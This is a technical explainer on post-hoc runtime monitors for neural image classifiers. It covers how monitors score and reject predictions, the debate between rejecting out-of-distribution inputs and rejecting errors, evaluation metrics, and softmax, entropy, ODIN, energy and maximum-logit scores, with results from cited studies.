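# Post-hoc monitors for neural classifiers: how they are built, tuned and compared, and where they fail

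## What a post-hoc monitor is

A post-hoc monitor is a function that runs beside a trained neural classifier and accepts or rejects each of its predictions. "Post-hoc" means that engineers build the monitor after training and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. In a car that uses a classifier to recognize traffic signs, for example, the monitor accepts or rejects a prediction such as "speed limit 50", and after a rejection the car can hand control to the driver or switch to a more cautious routine. Other names for such monitors include runtime monitor, safety monitor and out-of-distribution detector. The names come from research communities that worked largely apart. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces this split through machine learning and safety engineering. Most of the published experiments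 use image classifiers.

### From image to predicted class

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested monitors on a LeNet, a small image network with about 100,000 parameters. One of the network's tasks was to sort photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes.

A photograph enters this network as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. Every layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, *x*), which replaces negative values with zero. If $f^l$ stands for layer $l$, the whole network is the chain $f^L(\ldots f^2(f^1(x)))$. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for one image are its features, or activations. The last hidden layer (the penultimate layer of the network) has 128 neurons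 in this LeNet, so at that point 128 numbers stand for the photograph. The final layer turns them into 43 logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities also sum to one whatever the photograph shows, so a classifier trained on 43 traffic signs spreads the entire probability over those signs even when the picture is of an elephant.

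A monitor can read the input image, the activations of a hidden layer, the logits or softmax output, or several of these together. It works in what Dario and colleagues call the gray-box setting, where a monitor may observe any input, internal state or output of the model but may not change or retrain it.

### Scores, thresholds and regions

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, define a monitor as a binary classifier whose job is to filter out the unsafe predictions of another classifier. Most monitors get to their yes or no by way of a single number, the score $S(x)$, which they compare with a fixed threshold $\tau$:

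$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } S(x) > \tau \\ 0 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this form, a high score marks a suspicious input. Many published scores, such as the highest softmax probability, measure confidence instead, and the monitor rejects inputs that score below the threshold. Changing the sign of the score converts one form into the other. In both forms, a stricter threshold blocks more wrong predictions but also more correct ones.

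Some monitors store a region of activation space and check whether a new activation lies inside it, instead of computing a score. The simplest region is a box. For each neuron in a chosen layer, the engineer records the smallest and largest values that occurred on the training images, and the monitor rejects any image that pushes a neuron outside its interval. If a neuron stayed between 0 and 3.2 on the training images, the monitor treats an image that drives it to 3.3 the same as one that drives it to 40, and rejects both.

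Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, call monitors with a yes/no output qualitative and those with a graded score quantitative. They made a box monitor quantitative by measuring how far an activation lies from the centre of a cluster of training activations, relative to the size of the box around that cluster. With a graded score, an operator can rank inputs by how suspicious they are and adjust the balance between false alarms and missed detections by changing a single threshold.

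A monitor is hard-coded if engineers fix both its rule and its boundary before deployment and no input during operation changes them. The numbers usually come from training data rather than being written by hand. Lukina and colleagues object that such a monitor cannot distinguish a novelty that has appeared many times from one that has never appeared. In their alternative, a person supplies the correct label for each rejected input, and the monitor and a copy of the network adapt as the labels arrive.

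### Why engineers add one

A classifier can assign a high softmax probability to a wrong label, even when the input is unlike its training data, so the softmax output is not a sufficient warning of error. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. Around 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1. The 40% figure should not be generalised, because it comes from one pair of datasets, and the tutorial itself names its reliance on a single set of unfamiliar images as an example of unprincipled data collection.

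The system also cannot look up whether a prediction was right, because the true label is missing at run time. A conventional safety monitor can compare a measured speed or distance with a rule, but Ferreira and colleagues note that image classification usually has no source outside machine learning that could confirm or refute the answer. A monitor therefore has to work from indirect signs of a problem.

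The usual remedy for unfamiliar inputs is retraining, which is slow. Lukina and colleagues give the example of a robot assistant in a new home that meets objects from classes missing from its training set. Someone has to notice the new objects, collect and label enough examples, and retrain the classifier from scratch. Until then, the classifier keeps making errors, which may go unnoticed. Building a basic box monitor takes only one pass of the existing training images through the unchanged network.

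Formal verification would offer more than either, because it aims at a proof. Given a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden outcome, a verifier tries to prove that no input in the set leads to that outcome. The problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. The best verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Their proofs can be trusted, but they may fail to find a proof for a property that holds.

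Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, which presents a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, called verification "essentially infeasible" for practical networks. Tools can now verify more than that phrase suggests, but not enough to replace monitors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the field as an open problem. One of the competition's tasks used two networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The best tool settled 80% of the 200 properties, proving 127 and finding counterexamples to 33, with a limit of 100 seconds each. This is a respectable result, since the task's designers had removed the properties that a simple method could already prove. However, the competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000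 parameters and classified about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The largest image classifier, VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, appeared in just 18 test cases.

Speed is the smaller problem. The image-classification properties in such competitions mostly concern whether a small change to a given picture can change its class. Azeem and colleagues point out that such a proof may cover a traffic sign in noise or rain, but not a billboard with an elephant on it. A faster verifier would not solve this, because nobody has a formal description of all the pictures that are not traffic signs.

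Monitoring takes less computation than a proof, as Azeem and colleagues note, but it can still take longer than classification. In the benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, three monitors took between 0.02 and 0.22 seconds per image, while the classifier took at most 0.007 seconds. The ratio is partly due to the small size of the LeNet classifier.

### Three kinds of threat

To test a monitor, researchers mix ordinary test images with images that are likely to cause errors. Dang and colleagues sort the troublesome images into three groups:

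- **Novelty** is an input from a class that the classifier does not know. Ferreira and colleagues gave their traffic-sign classifier pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes such as dogs and cars. Every prediction is then wrong, because the right answer is not among the 43 on offer.
- **Covariate shift** is a changed appearance of a known class. The same benchmark added artificial snow to the traffic signs, from a light dusting to a heavy fall. The classifier may or may not still name the sign correctly.
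- **Adversarially altered inputs** are images that someone has changed on purpose to cause an error, often too slightly for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, works out for each pixel which direction of change would increase the classifier's error and moves every pixel a small step that way.

Azeem and colleagues stress that a monitor that does well on one kind of unfamiliar data may do badly on another, so researchers have good reason to report results for each threat separately. Whether a monitor should reject a snowy sign that the classifier still gets right depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions.

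### Counting errors

From here on, *positive* means "should be rejected". A true positive is a prediction the monitor rightly rejects, and a true negative is one it rightly accepts. A false positive, or false alarm, is a prediction the monitor rejects but should accept. A false negative, or miss, is one it accepts but should reject.

For example, a monitor might check 1,000 predictions, 100 of which should be rejected. If it rejects 150, 80 of them correctly, it has 80 true positives (TP), 70 false positives (FP), 20 false negatives (FN) and 830 true negatives (TN).

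| Metric | Formula | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.53 | Share of rejections that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | Share of bad predictions that the monitor rejects |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.92 | Share of good predictions that the monitor accepts |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.64 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
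| g-mean | √(recall × specificity) | 0.86 | Geometric mean of recall and specificity |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.61 | 1 is always right, 0 no better than chance, −1 always wrong |

The miss rate is one minus recall, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when bad predictions are rare. A monitor that accepted everything would score 90% here while catching no errors. Recall alone is also misleading because it ignores false alarms. In one test by Ferreira and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy snow, a box monitor had a recall of 1.0 because it rejected nearly everything. Its false-alarm rate was also 1.0, and its Matthews correlation was 0.

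Precision and F1 depend on the mix of inputs as well as on the monitor. If 500 of the 1,000 predictions were bad and recall and specificity stayed the same, precision would rise from 0.53 to 0.91 and F1 from 0.64 to 0.85, while the g-mean would not change.

All six figures describe a monitor at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random bad input, which the monitor should reject, scores as more suspicious than a random good input, which it should accept. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The bad input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but Dang and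 colleagues caution that it may not be easy to find. Azeem and colleagues could not compute an AUROC for the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary.

The miss rate at 95% acceptance measures the monitor at one point on the curve. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of the good inputs pass, then reports the share of bad inputs that also pass, where a lower share is better.

Papers disagree about which class is positive, and many choose the inputs that should be accepted. These papers call a miss a "false positive" and use FPR@95 for the miss rate when 95% of those inputs are accepted. Dang and colleagues, who follow the same convention as this report, call that rate FNR@95TNR. Swapping the labels raises the example monitor's F1 from 0.64 to 0.95 without changing any of its decisions. The g-mean and the Matthews correlation stay the same, and so does AUROC if the direction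 of the score is also reversed.

All of these metrics require correct labels, which are available for a test set but not for the inputs a deployed system receives. Lukina and colleagues can compute only precision at run time, using the rejected inputs that a person has labelled. Accepted inputs are not labelled, so the monitor's misses among them can't be counted.

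## Deciding what the monitor should reject

A monitor can be designed to reject unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or to reject wrong predictions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) named the second task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If snow makes a traffic sign unfamiliar but the classifier still reads it correctly, an OOD monitor should reject the image and an OMS monitor should accept it.

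Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's prediction, $\Omega(x)$ for the true label and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ for the set of in-distribution (ID) inputs. The two ideal monitors are then

$$m_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } x \notin \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m_{\text{OMS}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

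Only the OMS rule contains $f$. If engineers retrain the classifier on the same data, it will get some different images wrong, which changes the OMS target but not the OOD target.

For a classifier that knows ten classes, including cats and dogs, the four possible cases look like this:

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input (ID)** | An ordinary cat, labelled "cat". Both targets: accept | An ordinary dog, labelled "cat". OOD: accept. OMS: reject |
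| **Unfamiliar input (OOD)** | A blurred dog, labelled "dog". OOD: reject. OMS: accept | An elephant, labelled "dog". Both targets: reject |

The targets differ on whether the monitor should reject the ordinary dog and the blurred dog. Mistakes on ordinary images are not rare. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, and the network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images, including 67 dogs that it labelled as cats. A perfect OOD monitor would accept all 708 errors.

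### The case against OOD as a target

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers add a monitor to stop errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. Researchers already have labelled test images and the classifier's predictions, so they can directly measure how well a monitor detects errors.

The proxy is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and their network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show at which step the images become OOD. An engineer could call a set of images OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit, but that definition cannot classify a single image. In practice, researchers label the test split of the training dataset as ID and choose or create another dataset as OOD.

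OMS has a milder version of the same problem, because judging whether a prediction is correct requires a true label, and some images have no clear one. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a dog in an almost white picture is still a dog. Ferreira and colleagues put all-black frames and similar images in a separate category, anomalies, because these images no longer have a meaning that a classifier could get right.

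To test how well OOD detection works as a proxy for detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets: three with novel classes, three with covariate shifts and three with adversarial attacks. They used two networks per dataset, for a total of 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many classification errors it would catch. Its median recall was below 0.93 even on novel classes, where it should do best because every prediction is wrong. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

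The 7% of missed errors depends on the mix of inputs. When most inputs are familiar, even a perfect OOD detector can miss most errors. Suppose a classifier with 93% accuracy on ordinary images receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 novel ones. It makes 700 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the novel ones, so a perfect detector catches 93% of the errors. With only 100 novel images, the same detector catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%.

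The target also affects which monitor looks best. Among the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

The choice of target also affects how a monitor is built. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are familiar, so under the OOD target they belong in the data that define normal behaviour, but under the OMS target they are errors, and including them stretches the boxes. Leaving such images out takes almost no effort, and when Guérin and colleagues did so, the mean recall of a box monitor rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test across the scenarios found a slight loss.

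*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) takes much the same position by redefining "in-distribution" to cover only images on which the model's prediction matches human expectation. An ordinary photo of a dog therefore counts as OOD if the model classifies it as "cat".

### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, argues that a model should make no prediction for inputs that differ in meaning from its training data. It also defines out-of-distribution inputs more broadly, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The phrase "does not want" allows a developer to reject a kind of input as a matter of policy, even if the classifier often handles it well.

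One reason for such a policy is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. In the brightness example, the network was still right on 38% of the most heavily brightened images. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so luck does not explain every correct answer, but nobody would rely on a classifier that is wrong 62% of the time. A perfect OMS monitor would accept exactly the 38% that were right. Real monitors make mistakes, and where they cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, it is safer to reject every input from that condition. The argument for the OOD target therefore depends on how well a real monitor can recognise errors under that condition.

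A monitor could also reject predictions that lack proper grounds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output layer normally relies, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope" too, although Guérin and colleagues defined that term only by whether the prediction is correct.

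The two targets normally agree for novel classes, and Ferreira and colleagues made this a fixed rule in their benchmark. They gave Belgian traffic signs to a classifier trained on German ones, and some of the new classes resembled known ones. If the monitor accepted an image from a new class, they counted it as a miss whatever label the classifier had chosen, because they regard any decision about a class the classifier wasn't trained on as unsafe.

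An OOD alarm also has uses beyond blocking one prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes alarms that trigger retraining of both the classifier and the detector, and a revision of the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe). A run of unfamiliar images is informative for this purpose even if the classifier classified them all correctly.

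### Simple softmax scores when errors count

If the monitor's purpose is to catch errors, methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs have to be compared with simple measures of confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, using scores from four research fields that had rarely been compared with one another. They tested the scores on six image datasets, including wildlife-camera and biomedical images, with convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The errors came from ordinary test images, unseen varieties of known classes, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes.

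Their metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. Lower is better. The following results, multiplied by 1,000, are for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 everyday classes. They compare the highest softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance, an OOD score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

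| Source of errors | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Image corruptions | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes: house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |

The distance score beat softmax only on new classes, and not on all of them. On wildlife images from classes held out of training, it did worse than softmax, scoring 360 against 267 (lower is better). Over the whole benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat the softmax baselines across realistic sources of error. Those baselines included the plain softmax probability and its average over 50 runs with randomly disabled neurons.

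In 32-bit precision, many high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers. Comparisons that use 32-bit numbers can therefore make the softmax score look worse than it is.

Small differences between methods in the benchmark deserve little weight. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) evaluated the same benchmark with a revised metric and found that the ranking of methods changed substantially. When testing methods on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, so the benchmark did not test all errors together.

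Gogulapati found a similar advantage for softmax in detecting ordinary mistakes alone. The highest softmax probability reached an AUROC of 92%, and the distance to the centre of the predicted class reached 82%. Combining that distance with two softmax-based scores gave 88%, worse than softmax alone. The 5,000 predictions ranked as most reliable included 8 errors when ranked by the entropy of the softmax output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and 34 when ranked by the combination. The experiment used one training run and a very simple distance, so it does not rule out better combinations.

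Combining scores makes more sense when a system has to catch both misclassified examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. According to *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023), the best strategy has to trade off detecting misclassified examples against separating in-distribution (ID) from OOD inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave each task its own score and threshold. Their system accepts a prediction only if the input passes an OOD check and the softmax probability is high enough. They mixed ID and OOD images in one test and counted every accepted OOD image as an error.

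On CIFAR-100, with AURC again multiplied by 1,000, softmax alone scored 203 when the OOD images resembled the training data (near OOD) and 368 when they did not (far OOD). Adding the best OOD score lowered these figures to 196 and 313. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, AURC fell from 241 to 226 for near OOD and from 98 to 77 for far OOD. The added score therefore helped more with far OOD images.

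These gains are optimistic because Li and colleagues picked the best pair of thresholds on the test data, where the best pair can never do worse than a single threshold. In a fairer check, they set the thresholds on one kind of OOD image and tested on another, and using both scores still helped slightly. With correctly accepted predictions as the positives, F1 was 24.4% for softmax, 24.9% for the OOD score and 26.0% for both together.

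### Separate monitors for separate threats

Dario and colleagues add a third target, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. Their framework assigns one type of monitor to each threat:

- An ODD monitor checks operating conditions against written rules, often with data from other sensors.
- An OOD monitor looks for inputs that satisfy the ODD but differ from the training data. It may read only the input and data about it.
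- An OMS monitor reads the network's activations or outputs and looks for signs of an error.

Under this scheme, most published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors, because they take activations or outputs as input. Dario and colleagues reason that an unusual activation pattern may come from an unusual image or from the network processing a normal one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Guérin and colleagues use OOD and OMS only to name the goal a monitor is evaluated against, so the same box monitor could be called either.

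Dario and colleagues tried the framework on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images showed positions within the specified landing approach, so they discarded the rest. Their test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough.

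The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, for example whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and rolled by at most 10 degrees. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each image, and rejected extreme values. The OMS monitor was a box monitor built from the network's correct detections. The results below are percentages of all test images:

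| Monitors | Errors rejected (safety gain) | Errors accepted (residual hazard) | Correct outputs rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The monitors caught largely different errors, so their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. Together they rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The OOD monitor alone was hardly better than chance, rejecting 19% of the images and catching 20% of the errors. The OMS monitor also caught 20% of the errors but rejected only 11% of the images. The ODD monitor was close to chance too, but it is meant to reject positions outside the specification even when the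 network handles them correctly, and this scoring penalizes those rejections.

The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images. Under light noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images. The OOD monitor rejected all of these, along with nearly every correct output, while the OMS monitor caught only an eighth of the errors. Under medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, but the OOD monitor rejected about as many images as it had without corruption. The blur barely affected the four image properties that the monitor uses.

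Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in the order ODD, OOD, OMS. They accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images, which should be rare, but conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

### What to write down before choosing a signal

A builder can settle the following points before looking at any softmax output or activation:

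- What counts as a wrong prediction. In the runway experiment, the overlap between the predicted and the true box had to be at least 0.7, where 0.5 is more usual. A looser limit would have turned some errors into correct outputs.
- What to do with a correct prediction on an unfamiliar input. A traffic-sign monitor might accept a snowy sign that the classifier reads correctly, but reject every picture that shows none of the 43 known signs.
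- The operating conditions, as ranges that a sensor can measure, and who or what checks them.
- The expected threats and their likely frequency. Dang and colleagues distinguish threats that a safety analysis has identified in advance from unforeseen ones, because engineers can use examples of a known threat when they set the threshold.
- What the system does after a rejection, and how many misses and false alarms it can tolerate. On unaltered traffic signs, Ferreira and colleagues measured a Matthews correlation of 0.96 for the classifier alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 after adding a monitor.
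- The exact version of the classifier. If the target is OMS, a retrained network needs a new set of error labels and a new test of the monitor.

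## Monitors that read the softmax output or the logits

Monitors that use the output the classifier already produces need the least extra computation. They compute a score from the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes or from the softmax probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_K$. All of these scores except entropy measure confidence, so a low value is suspicious.

### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

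The standard baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The monitor takes the probability of the predicted class,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i,$$

and compares it with the threshold. The rationale is empirical: classifiers tend to give their errors and unfamiliar inputs a lower top probability than inputs they get right. On CIFAR-10, wrong predictions still had an average probability of 80%, yet the score separated them from correct ones with an AUROC of 93%. A digit classifier that received random noise put 91% on some digit on average. The AUROC was nevertheless 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. The probability is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but a useful way to rank inputs. The ranking gets worse as the unfamiliar inputs come closer to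 the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech and had learned from newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on blog posts.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why unfamiliar images tend to score lower. Ignoring a small constant, the logit of class $i$ is the dot product of the penultimate features $h$ and a weight vector $w_i$, which equals $\|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The network's filters respond strongly to the patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, or combines them oddly, so $h$ is usually shorter and points less clearly towards any one class. A shorter $h$ shrinks the gaps between the logits, which flattens the probabilities.

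Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of its largest entry:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A monitor can also use the entropy of the softmax output, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and treat high values as suspicious. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, because the second distribution is more spread out. With two classes, entropy and the maximum probability always rank inputs the same way. With more classes the rankings can differ, though usually not by much. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals $\log K - H$ for $K$ classes, and its AUROC closely tracked that of the maximum probability. Variants of entropy give small probabilities more or less weight. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training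 Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines several, including collision entropy, $-\log \sum_i p_i^2$, which small probabilities hardly affect.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.936 at the usual temperature, $T = 1$. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives (2, 0.5, 0) and lowers the top probability to 0.736. The predicted class stays the same because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest.

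Temperature scaling is usually used for calibration, which means making predictions with a stated probability of 80% correct 80% of the time. Engineers choose the temperature $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true labels on a set of labelled examples, as described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this the simplest and fastest correction, and often the most effective.

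Changing the temperature helps a monitor only if it changes how the inputs are ranked. Otherwise, moving the threshold would have the same effect. With two classes the ranking never changes, but with three or more it can. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar picture produces 3, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ the dog scores 0.881 and the unfamiliar picture 0.909, so the unfamiliar picture is wrongly ranked higher. At $T = 5$ the dog ranks higher, with 0.554 against 0.477, because raising the temperature gives more weight to the large gap between the dog and truck logits relative to the small gap between dog and cat.

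Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, observed this pattern in real networks and built a monitor on it. Their method, ODIN, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image:

1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class $\hat{y}$.
2. Run a backward pass to find, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the probability of $\hat{y}$.
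3. Move every pixel a small step $\varepsilon$ in that direction: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big)$.
4. Run $\tilde{x}$ through the network and compare its top probability at temperature $T$ with the threshold.

The pixel step resembles the fast gradient sign attack, but it raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction instead of increasing its error. For a small $\varepsilon$, the log-probability rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the step widens the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar images.

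ODIN cut the miss rate at 95% acceptance from 34.7% to 4.3% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar data. Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little difference. The gain was much smaller when the unfamiliar images came from the same collection as the training data. On three networks trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, with the other 20 as the unfamiliar data, the miss rate started between 80% and 84% and fell by 2 to 4 points.

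These results also depended on OOD examples, since Liang, Li and Srikant chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset. They report that the choice of tuning dataset appeared unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) still changed the procedure so that the search for $\varepsilon$ needs no OOD images, because examples of every kind of unfamiliar input a deployed monitor will receive aren't available in advance.

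### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) both give a top probability of 0.936. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and neither temperature scaling nor entropy can recover it.

This loss matters if familiar inputs tend to have a higher level than unfamiliar ones. Two scores keep the level. The maximum logit is simply

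$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i z_i,$$

which is 4 in the first case and 14 in the second. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The energy score gives 4.07 and 14.07. Energy is the negative of this score, so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high energy score. The score is at least the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The two scores therefore often rank inputs similarly.

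Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how energy relates to softmax with an identity:

$$\log \max_i p_i = \max_i z_i - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes what the terms have in common. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They also tried temperatures up to 1,000 in the energy formula. Higher values made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate, so they recommend $T = 1$, which leaves nothing to tune.

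Ordinary training does not fully support Liu and colleagues' description of the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. A classifier is trained to minimise the negative log-probability of the correct label, which depends only on the softmax output. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits therefore changes the energy score but not the loss. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) calls this overall level of the logits an "extra degree of freedom" and uses it to define a density over inputs. Training does influence the level indirectly, but the loss does not determine it for unfamiliar images. Each training step pushes the correct logit up and the others down, and once the correct class has more than half the probability, this raises the energy score of the training image.

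The overall level of the logits can even be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested networks that predict patients' survival from medical scans. Their logits were strongly negative for familiar scans and less negative for unfamiliar ones. The energy score was therefore higher for the unfamiliar scans, and the monitor confused the two groups.

### When the maximum logit helps

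The argument for the maximum logit is strongest when a classifier has many similar classes. If the classifier assigns a clear photograph of a dog a logit of 12 for each of two nearly identical breeds and a logit near 0 for every other class, the top probability is about 0.5. A softmax monitor would flag the photograph, although the only ambiguity is between the two breeds. The maximum logit is still 12, so a monitor that uses it would be less likely to flag the photograph.

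*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) reports the gains expected from this argument on large datasets. For a network trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% with softmax to 85.8% with the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, it rose from 90.08% to 90.22%. Much of the Places365 gain came from artificial images. The AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of new scene types. The maximum logit also works for classifiers that can give one image several labels, where softmax doesn't fit because the labels aren't mutually exclusive.

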